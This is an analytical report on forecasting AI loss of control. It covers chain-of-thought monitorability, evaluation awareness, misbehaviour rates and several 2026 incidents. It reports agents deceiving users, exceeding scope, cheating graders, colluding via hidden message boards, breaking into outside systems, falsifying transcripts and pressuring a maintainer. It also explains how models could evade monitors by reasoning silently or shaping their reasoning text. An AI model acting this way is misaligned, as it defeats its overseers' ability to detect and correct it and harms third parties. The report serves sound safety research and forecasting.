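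The problems are mathematical, and their difficulty is measured by the estimated time a strong competition student would need to solve them. Models the Institute had tested earlier could solve problems of up to about six minutes. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026, could solve problems of about 40 minutes. That is nearly a sevenfold increase, or 2.7 doublings.

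On a job that would take a person 40 hours, a model that had to write something down after every six minutes' worth of thinking would leave a monitor about 400 notes to read. If it could go 40 minutes between notes, it would leave 60. This assumes that the ability to reason silently carries over from mathematics to other kinds of work, which is uncertain. Competition problems are short and self-contained, whereas an agent evading oversight would have to keep track of a changing situation. A model that can reason silently may also still write its reasoning out when it has the chance.

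Developers may be able to predict further increases in silent ability, meaning how well models reason without writing. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found that silent ability is greater when the base model (the model before its later stages of training) is better at predicting text, and that some changes to a model's architecture also increase it. Developers know both factors well before release. Pachocki and colleagues call silent ability an imperfect proxy for monitorability, but they expect monitoring models through their chain of thought to become harder as the models scale up.

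### A trend that jumped

A model that does write out its reasoning might still control what the text reveals. In a March 2026 study, OpenAI and several universities measured this ability by giving models problems with instructions about how to write the reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or using a particular style. The study covered more than 13,000 tasks and 13 models from several developers. According to Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*, the share of reasoning texts that followed the instruction ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. This was reassuring, because a model that can't shape its reasoning when told to probably can't do so in secret.

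Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that by that autumn, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking.

The 15% and 61% figures, recorded about half a year apart, may not be comparable because the test conditions may have differed. Both sets of results come from more than 13,000 tasks that measure the same ability, so OpenAI probably used the same benchmark. However, the autumn figures cover only reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (word fragments), or very roughly 550 to 950 words, while the March range has no stated length. The AI Security Institute found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. If the reasoning in March was longer on average, that alone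 would have lowered the scores.

The three autumn figures use the same length range, so they are comparable. They also show how much a forecast depends on the scale. The table gives three forecasts for Astra that someone could have made from its two predecessors.

| Method | Forecast for Astra |
|---|---|
| Repeat the latest score | 16% |
| Add the same number of percentage points again | 31% |
| Multiply the odds by the same factor again | 68% |
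| Actual result | 61% |

The odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) rose about 11-fold from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 and about eightfold from GPT-5.6 to Astra. They therefore grew fairly steadily, even though the percentages seem to jump. This kind of growth is hard to see when percentages are near zero. GPT-5.5's 1.7% falls inside the range from March, so a forecaster would have had little reason to think anything was changing until GPT-5.6 appeared.

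Two predecessors are too few to establish a trend, and it is easy to choose a scale that fits once the results are known. But the method does make a testable prediction. If the odds grow eightfold again, OpenAI's next comparable model will score about 93% at this length. After that, the test will be able to register little further change, and evaluators will need to use longer reasoning. Forecasters could publish probabilities for such results before each release and build a calibration record within a year or two.

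The causes give some reason to expect further increases in models' control over their reasoning text. Pachocki and colleagues found that this control can grow with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and with training on text that other models wrote. But a forecast also needs to estimate how likely models are to use this ability without being told to. In its tests, the Institute told models explicitly what to omit, and it gives no figure for how often they do this unprompted. The closest evidence comes from OpenAI, which found that Astra sometimes wrote much less reasoning after researchers told it that a monitor was reading.

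### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be in a test. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

This affects control because developers decide what access to give a model partly on the basis of how it behaves in tests. If it behaves better when it recognises one, they will underestimate the risk. Let a be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test and adapts, and suppose that it never misbehaves in those runs. If m is the misbehaviour rate that testers measure, the rate when the model does not suspect a test is

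r = m / (1 − a)

If *a* were 96%, the real rate would be 25 times the measured one, so a measured rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean a real rate of 1 in 40. That is close to a worst case, because a model that considers whether it is in a test may decide that it isn't, or may behave the same way regardless. If the model adapted in only half of that 96% of runs, the factor would be about two. Evaluators need to know how often recognition changes behaviour, which the 96% figure does not show.

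Measured evaluation awareness could also fall just because a model writes less, since evaluators often detect it by reading the chain of thought. A fall would be reassuring only if the model had not also become better at reasoning without writing it out or at controlling what it writes in its reasoning.

The Institute's interviews in spring 2026 also found that experts disagree about how much "honeypots" can prove. These tests are controlled scenarios that give a model an opportunity to misbehave. As models become more aware that they are being tested, sceptics have a stronger case for doubting the result when a model passes. If a model misbehaves even though it suspects a test, that is still evidence of a problem.

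### What the AI Security Institute expected and found

For *Loss of Oversight*, published in May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, governments, non-profit organisations and universities to predict how oversight would change. They concluded that existing techniques mostly worked, but only because of features that AI systems happened to have at the time. Models reasoned in readable text, had limited ability to game tests, and represented concepts internally in ways that people could partly interpret.

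They identified more than 20 ways in which these features could erode. Some were already under way, such as models recognizing tests more often. Others depended on design choices that developers might never make. For example, a "latent reasoning" model would reason in internal numerical states instead of text, removing much of what monitors now read. The experts disagreed on whether such designs would become the norm. They also disagreed on whether, if an agent's reasoning became unreadable, monitoring its actions and blocking or reversing suspicious ones would be enough to prevent harm.

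Taylor and his co-authors assigned probabilities to the individual pathways. "Likely" meant a 55% to 75% chance that a problem would reach the stated severity before AI fully automates AI research. This is more precise than most expert surveys, but a forecaster who wants a calendar date must also forecast when that automation will happen. An error in that date would carry over to every pathway.

In December the Institute followed up with *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which tracked the relevant features in pre-release tests of new models. Many of these features were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". The figures for silent problem-solving and evaluation awareness come from this paper. In a simulated test, recent models also succeeded more often than earlier ones at taking forbidden actions without alerting a monitor that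 saw only their actions.

The forecast was moderately impressive. Within seven months, several features had changed in the direction the May report predicted, though some changed faster than it expected. But the same institute made the prediction and judged the outcome, and it could choose which features to measure. Developers' own findings make the result more convincing, because companies have little incentive to exaggerate weaknesses in their products. 凤凰网科技 reports that Google DeepMind acknowledged Gemini 4 Argon was less monitorable than earlier versions, and OpenAI reported a significant decline in the monitorability of Astra's reasoning.

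### Evidence that oversight still works

None of these measurements means that monitors have stopped working. Taylor described oversight in May as "Not great, not terrible", because people could usually catch models that deliberately did something bad. The Institute still considered monitoring useful in December, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. Models also have the most trouble controlling what they write under those conditions. A complicated, months-long rogue deployment might therefore remain easier to detect than a brief one.

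*Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper that predates Astra, reports that monitors catch more when they read the chain of thought than when they see only actions, and that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor. It found that leading models were generally, though not perfectly, monitorable. Some of this seems to hold for Astra too. OpenAI disclosed that Astra agents had tried to interfere with its monitoring, but their reasoning remained transparent in those cases, and METR found no evidence that any agent had successfully tampered with it.

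Some measured misbehaviour rates have also fallen. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra produced about half as many of the more serious misalignment flags as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express. This is encouraging but ambiguous, because the number of flags depends on both how often a model misbehaves and how often the monitor detects it. The flags would halve if Astra misbehaved half as often and the detection rate stayed the same, but also if Astra misbehaved just as often and the detection rate dropped from 80% to 40%. OpenAI could distinguish between these explanations by planting known cases of misbehaviour in both sets of runs and measuring how many the monitor detects.

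New tools may replace some of what text-based monitoring loses. A probe is a small program that reads a model's internal activity and estimates whether a concept, such as deception, is present. Taylor reports that developers are beginning to use simple probes in some products, but that more advanced methods are still too experimental for broad use where safety depends on them. OpenAI is investigating monitors based on internal activity because of what it found with Astra.

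How much a probe adds depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the monitor that reads text. If each misses 20% of misbehaviour, together they miss only 4% when their errors are independent, but still 20% when they miss the same cases. Research into which methods fail together is among the work Taylor would most like to see. Until that is known, a forecaster should give probes some credit for slowing the decline but should not multiply miss rates as if the errors were independent.

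### The people doing the overseeing

The indicators so far all describe models and the programs that monitor them, but human oversight can weaken even if neither changes. Bollinger and colleagues argue that forecasters should track the quality of human review as well as whether it formally exists. They cite reports of military officers who approved the output of AI targeting systems in as little as 20 seconds, without examining how the system had classified its targets. At that speed, one reviewer could approve 1,440 items in an eight-hour day. Because a person took part in every decision, a count of human approvals would have shown full oversight.

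Review time is easy to record, and a steady fall could be an early sign that oversight is weakening, but it could also mean that the tasks have become simpler or the reviewers more experienced. Planting known errors in the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch would be a better measure. If they catch 90% in January and 60% of equally difficult errors in December, oversight has weakened, even though a human still signs every approval. The planted errors would have to look like ordinary work, because people are more careful when they recognise a test.

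## Estimating how often deployed systems will misbehave

The amount of harm that a weakened monitor or a hurried reviewer misses depends on how often agents misbehave. This frequency, called propensity, is the second factor in the probability of loss of control, and it is harder to forecast than capability. The failures that matter most may be too rare for any practical test to find, but a system that carries out millions of tasks a day could still produce them regularly.

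### What a clean test leaves open

Suppose a company runs an agent on 50,000 test tasks and finds no failures. If every task has the same chance of failure, p, and the tasks are independent, the probability of a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ, where n is the number of tests. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound, the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the bound is

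p ≈ 3/n

If a system has no failures in n independent tests, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 50,000 tests, the bound is 6 in 100,000. If an agent passes all 50,000 and then does 10 million tasks a day, up to about 600 failures a day would be consistent with its test results.

The figure of 600 failures a day is an upper bound, and the true number could be zero. But an agent that fails once in a million tasks would pass the same test 95% of the time and then, at 10 million tasks a day, fail about ten times a day. For failures so serious that one is too many, testing alone can't bring the upper bound low enough. At the same volume, a failure that occurs once in a billion tasks has a 97% chance of happening at least once within a year. To lower the upper bound to one failure a year, the company would need to run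 about 11 billion tests without a failure.

The rule also assumes that evaluators notice every failure. If their monitor catches only a fraction d of failures, the bound becomes 3/(nd). If it misses half, the upper limit rises to 1,200 failures a day.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A test that records only passes and failures doesn't show how likely a model is to fail. A model might refuse one harmful request every time and another 999 times in 1,000, but a single attempt at each would probably give the same result. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses such differences to predict failures that nobody has seen yet.

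Their method starts with each query's elicitation probability, p, the chance that one output in response to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. Evaluators can estimate it by running the query many times. If the behaviour is a specific piece of text, they can calculate the text's probability directly from the model, which is much cheaper. They then convert each probability into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

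The score rises with p, so the queries keep their order. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other maxima, gives a reason to expect a simple pattern among the highest scores. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then for a common type of distribution (the Gumbel type) its logarithm is close to a straight line at the top end:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

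Here a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. Among n queries, the top score should be near the level that a share 1/n of all queries exceeds. Setting S to 1/n and solving for the score gives a forecast for any volume:

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

The last step turns the score back into a probability, p = exp(−exp(−ψ)). In the invented example below, the evaluators have measured the first two rows and extrapolated the others. For simplicity, the line runs through two points instead of ten.

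| Queries | Top score | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1 in 60 |

Each tenfold increase in queries adds the same amount to the score, but the probability rises quickly. The evaluators would almost certainly have seen no failures in 1,000 queries, but among 100,000 they should expect at least one query that produces the behaviour once in every 60 attempts.

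The same line also yields forecasts of the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold and of the aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n queries once. The queries' probabilities combine in the same way as the hazards of successive periods, so this risk can be high even when no single query is likely to cause a failure, as Jones and colleagues found.

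To check the method, the researchers generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For four Claude models, they used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, compared with a factor of 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. If the 72% and the 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the worst 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Those misses mostly concerned tiny probabilities, since the average error in absolute terms was under two percentage points. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler one.

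In a second experiment, closer to the subject of control, Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions that turn a model into, say, a medical or sales assistant) and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. They forecast what share of system prompts would make the model prefer the misaligned answer, using only samples in which none did. Their forecasts were typically off by a factor of 11, compared with more than 10,000 for forecasts using the bell curve.

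That is a large improvement, but picking an answer from a list is very different from what an agent does over several hours. Applying the method to agents would also be expensive. Running 1,000 tasks 100 times each would take 100,000 runs, and even then evaluators could not tell a probability of 1 in 1,000 from zero on any one task. The experiments extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, whereas using 50,000 tests to forecast a year of use at 10 million tasks a day would require extrapolating by nearly five. The forecasts also assume that users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers, but attackers adapt to the model they are attacking.

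### Replaying real use

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) deals with that last problem by starting from real conversations. The company removes the old model's final reply, has the new model write a replacement, and counts how often the new replies contain misbehaviour. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, it registered forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour and later compared them with the rates in actual use. It made similar forecasts in retrospect for other models in the GPT-5 series.

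The median error was a factor of 1.5, and the largest errors were around a factor of ten. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the new rate better than either OpenAI's difficult test prompts or the assumption that the old rate would continue. This is a good track record in a field where few other forecasts have one.

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At 10 million messages a day, such behaviour could still occur nearly 50 times a day. The simulation also regenerates only one reply, so it could miss problems that build up over a long run. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a case from limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that existing tests had not captured, and the company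 paused access.

### Measured rates

Published rates of misbehaviour for current models range from a few in 10,000 to more than half, mainly because evaluators give models very different opportunities to misbehave. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. It counted how often they completed a supply-chain attack, defined as planting malicious code in software outside the task's scope. GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity.

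Financial Express reports that GPT-5.5's count of zero came from a smaller set of runs. If there were 50 runs, a true rate of up to 6% would still be plausible by the rule of three, so GPT-5.5's rate might have been the same as Sol's.

Astra misbehaved much less often when its instructions set clearer limits. It completed the attack in 26 of 50 runs under the earlier wording, but in 4 of 49 when AISI told it that anything not listed was out of scope. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a separate AISI count, in which out-of-scope behaviour fell from 60 of 499 runs to 2 of 500 once the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. The measured rate for this one model therefore ranged from 0.4% to 52%, depending on the set-up and on what AISI counted.

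OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work used 54,218 real tasks from its own staff. Astra and Sol each continued every task from the same point, while another AI model simulated the software tools. A monitor graded the results for severity from 0 to 4. Severity 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above and Sol 73, a difference too large to be chance. At 10 million tasks a day, Astra's rate would mean about 6,300 such flags, although OpenAI cautions that work outside the company differs from work inside it.

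Neither model received a severity 4 flag, the category closest to loss of control, which OpenAI reserves for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. Even with no such flags, by the rule of three, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 1 in 18,000, or 550 a day at the same volume.

Apollo Research asked models to label data in a simulated research task. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and Sol did so in 36 of 100. If Apollo had tested Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsified labels.

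### Why propensity moves both ways

The table compares the two models on five tests that OpenAI, Apollo and AISI ran. The office work consists of deliberately ambiguous tasks in simulated email, browsing and sales software. OpenAI planted the off-limits service to tempt the models.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a simulated supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Attacking an off-limits service during very hard cyber tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
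| Causing a misaligned outcome in office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Falsifying data labels | 36% | 0.17% |
| Receiving a flag of severity 3 or above | 0.135% | 0.063% |

Astra is the more capable model, and it behaved better on four tests and worse on one. Other upgraded models have behaved worse than their predecessors. OpenAI found GPT-5.5 more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories of internal coding work. Financial Express, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI scrapped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it behaved more deceptively than its predecessor.

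Capability mostly rises because developers train for it in every generation, and an improvement in one skill tends to help with others. Training can either raise or lower the propensity to misbehave. Developers penalise the misbehaviour they know about, but they also reward finishing difficult tasks, and a model that has learned to persist may continue past a restriction. OpenAI attributes most misbehaviour in coding to models being overeager and reading instructions too permissively.

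Completed attacks may also have risen partly because models have become more skilled. A weaker model could attempt the same attack and fail, and it would then look better behaved in a count of completed attacks. AISI's measure of attempted cheating avoids this problem because it includes any attempt to go outside a task's scope or break its explicit rules. In July 2026, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), every model AISI tested had tried to cheat at least sometimes, and GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 12.6% of tests.

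The fall from 55.4% to zero is harder to interpret. OpenAI created that test after its models attacked Hugging Face and says it did not build training exercises to match the test, although it did penalise cheating elsewhere in training. If so, the result is evidence that what the model learned elsewhere carried over to the test. But Transformer quotes Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the attack, as saying that he does not find such drops from a high rate to about zero encouraging. AISI's results partly support his doubt, since Astra still attacked out-of-scope targets in a different kind of cyber task.

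A forecaster should therefore not extrapolate a trend in propensities to misbehave, as one might for time horizons. A more defensible forecast would start from the current rate and allow the next model's rate to be at least five times higher or lower, since Astra's rate was almost five times Sol's on the supply-chain test and less than a fifth of Sol's on office work.

### Forecasting propensity from training

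Knowing how a developer trained a model could narrow that range. The most direct evidence is about reward-seeking, a model's tendency to do whatever it expects its grader to reward. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs during training. As long as the grader rewards what the developer intended, a reward-seeking model and a well-aligned one behave identically, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them.

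Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other's implied the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. Any difference in their behavior had to come from the documents.

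The models were snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run focused on capabilities, with no safety training. With the early snapshot, the copy that believed the grader rewarded completion broke its promise 40% of the time, and the other copy did so 24% of the time. With the late snapshot, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding tests, sensitivity to the grader's supposed preferences also tended to rise during training, while sensitivity to the preferences of users and developers changed much less.

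Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase as companies do more reinforcement learning, because guessing what the grader will reward works in many environments. Safety training might reduce it in released models, but it might not, since a competent reward-seeker already scores well and leaves the training little to correct. The prediction rests on one training run of an older model, and the strength of the trend varied between tests. Still, a developer could repeat the measurement on its own snapshots and extrapolate the gap before release, much as METR extrapolates time horizons. Outsiders could not do this because they lack access to the snapshots.

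A more general explanation of how training changes behaviour comes from evolutionary biology. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how traits spread under selection. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's average level is

Δz = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where z is the trait, w is the reward and w̄ is the average reward. Suppose an agent skips asking for permission in 20% of its attempts, and that it succeeds in 60% of those attempts but only 50% of the others. If training reinforces attempts in proportion to their success, the share that skip permission rises to 23% after one round and 61% after ten, although nobody rewarded skipping it. If a penalty brings the success rate for skipping down to 40%, the share falls instead. A change of this kind in what developers reward is enough to reverse the direction of a propensity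 from one model to the next.

In the paper's simplest experiment, reward depends only on the quality of an action, but training strengthens a separate trait when it correlates positively with quality and weakens it when the correlation is negative. Training can't amplify the trait if no action ever displays it, so the outcome depends partly on the model's tendencies before reinforcement learning, which Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* also studies. In the mathematical model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate by the end if the training tasks are diverse enough.

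Based on these models, a forecaster can ask a developer how often the unwanted behaviour appears before reinforcement learning, whether it helps the AI model score well, and how varied the tasks are. The answers could indicate the direction of change but would not yet give a rate, because the correlation between the behaviour and reward can shift as the AI model learns, and the Price equation requires data that developers have only after training.

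### Tests that models recognise

Replaying real conversations also helps with evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can make measured rates of misbehavior too low. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that models reasoned about oversight in up to 76% of standard tests but in only 0.12% of real conversations, and that the replay simulation came close to the real figure.

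The advantage is smaller for coding agents. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the 54,218 tasks, and Sol's did in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model voiced this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol, which suggests that voiced suspicion does not explain its better record. This check would miss any suspicion the models did not voice. Apollo recorded awareness in 41% to 51% of Astra's runs, depending on how much reasoning the model did, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence in either direction.

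A model that recognises a test can also misbehave more often than it would in deployment. Astra often considered that AISI's environment might be simulated, and if it attacked only when it correctly concluded that nothing was real, the measured 29.2% would overstate the danger. AISI has one reason to doubt that explanation, because agents in an earlier cyber test with live internet access took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

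### Failures that come together

The calculations with the rule of three assume that failures are independent. But test tasks are often similar, and a model that handles one correctly will probably handle similar ones correctly too. Suppose the 50,000 clean tests consist of 500 groups of 100 similar tasks, with a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same group. The standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + 99 × 0.1, or 10.9, which leaves the equivalent of about 4,600 independent tests. This raises the ceiling from 600 failures a day to about 6,500.

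The danger of a given failure rate depends on whether failures in deployment are correlated. An average of 600 failures a day could come from unrelated mistakes that staff investigate one by one, or from a single day each year when 219,000 agents fail at once because they are copies of the same model and have met the same trigger. The second pattern is much more dangerous for control, and a company could go most of a year without seeing any sign of it.

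Agents can also influence each other, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. OpenAI now tests for this by letting an agent discover a simulated message board that contains improper instructions. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%, while Astra engaged in 27% and followed them in none. These tests cover only contact with unfamiliar agents. OpenAI had also noticed its agents communicating with others working for the same user, but it has published no measurements of how often that happens.

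## Learning from incidents that have already happened

Most published rates of misbehaviour come from simulations. Real incidents are rarer and harder to interpret, but they include kinds of failure that nobody thought to test for. Real incidents also have dates, so a forecaster can use them to estimate how often they happen and to check earlier predictions.

### METR's assessment of four companies

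The findings on rogue deployments described earlier come from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model, including its raw chain of thought, and private information about how they used and monitored their agents. METR sorted the evidence into means (what harm agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether an attempt could get past the safeguards).

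METR found that agents had considerable engineering skill but were weak at strategy and stealth. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded the limits set for them to finish or appear to finish. Outside artificial scenarios, however, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. Monitoring varied in quality but caught many instances of harmful behaviour. METR concluded from this that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust.

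METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, part of the evidence on motive, lists 44 cases in which an agent acted clearly against its user's intention. Of these, 18 came from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents and two from companies that shared them anonymously. In 25 cases the agent both exceeded its limits and deceived someone, and in five its deception could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44.

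METR relied on the companies' goodwill. Any of them could have left the exercise without METR telling the public, and METR left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment. METR also predicted that the plausible robustness of rogue deployments would "increase substantially in the coming months". The forecast has no probability or deadline, so it can't be scored numerically, but the events of the summer are relevant to it.

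### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into software and retrieve a hidden string. Each agent was supposed to work alone and offline, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, and most of them attacked Hugging Face to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it.

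OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among the 198, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. Its technical report also gives most of the dates below.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves the first message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the messages and gaining forbidden internet access |
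| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the messages, but the on-call team advises that the test can continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find a serious compromise and take the affected service offline |
| 7 July | Tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and reach the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts them off on the last day |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
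| 19 July | An alert goes off at OpenAI over agents' activity in the company's own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and stops the tests |

How long OpenAI took to notice depends on the starting point. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, puts the delay at a week, measured from the end of the attack to OpenAI's discovery of its own role. By the alert of 19 July, the agents had had internet access for 11 days, and 68 days had passed since the first message. Hugging Face, which was not running the agents, cut them off about two days after they broke in.

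The 68 days are the most worrying figure because OpenAI staff saw warning signs three times during that period. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. A forecaster should therefore estimate separately the chance that somebody notices a sign and the chance that the right people then act on it. If monitors catch 90% of cases but staff respond properly to only a quarter of the alarms, the effective detection rate is about 23%.

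OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had used its investigation to make the monitor better at detecting this kind of behaviour, so the estimate is weak evidence of how well the monitor would detect unfamiliar behaviour.

Shutting everything down also took time. OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had stopped all work involving the family of research models behind the attack, then found one more little-used version and shut it down on 29 July. Nothing suggests that this version resisted, but a delay like this could count as a failure under the question proposed earlier about whether a developer can stop its agents within a day. The question should exclude agents that staff overlooked.

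### What outside investigators could see

Wijk and two co-investigators, from METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and to seven agreed questions. These limits excluded the earlier messages, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The investigators could not run the model mainly responsible for the attack. Fortune (2026) questioned why OpenAI had imposed such limits, but Wijk and colleagues credit the company with inviting them back twice and supplying more data when they asked.

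The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts, covering just over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. Most were extremely long, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. Sol had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

The period they could not examine matters most to forecasters. Between 13 and 19 July, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's computing clusters. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who points out that public evidence does not rule out a lasting rogue deployment inside OpenAI afterwards, though he doubts there was one.

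### Scoring METR's prediction

OpenAI started the July agents itself, so they were not strictly a rogue deployment. But their actions were unauthorised, so they are still evidence about how well a rogue deployment could hide and survive.

METR had concluded in the spring that agents could not hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation or keep one going against a high-priority shutdown effort. The July agents did neither. They went unnoticed for 11 days while nobody was searching for them, and OpenAI stopped nearly everything within days of the search starting. The limit on agents tampering with their own records did weaken. No agent on METR's original list had done this effectively, but in July agents falsified entries in more than 7% of the transcripts, although all of these falsifications were small experiments and easy to spot.

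METR was therefore right about the direction, but the events in July do not show that agents had passed either of the limits it described. The prediction also took less foresight than it seems, because OpenAI's agents were already leaving each other messages a week before METR published it. A better test would be to repeat the assessment at the same four companies, which METR tentatively planned to do in late 2026.

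METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report that autumn can't take its place. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's own document. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but it covered AI that automates research, not agents hiding from their developer.

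### More incidents, and OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The tests took place with the contractor Irregular, whose test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet, although Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access. The earliest cases dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything. According to OpenAI (2026), Irregular told it on 29 July about a similar case involving an OpenAI model.

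AISI found its incident through security monitoring rather than such a search. On 28 July the monitoring flagged an unusual data transfer, and staff stopped every run within about an hour. By then, unsanctioned activity had been going on for up to three days. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

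Older cases became public later. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* reports that independent researchers revealed in September that OpenAI agents had used a German programming wiki as a message board, making about 17,000 edits in May and June. A week later OpenAI confirmed an attack on the software service RubyGems that had taken place two months before the one on Hugging Face, but said the agents had carried out only "benign tasks". Meta has also disclosed that its models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

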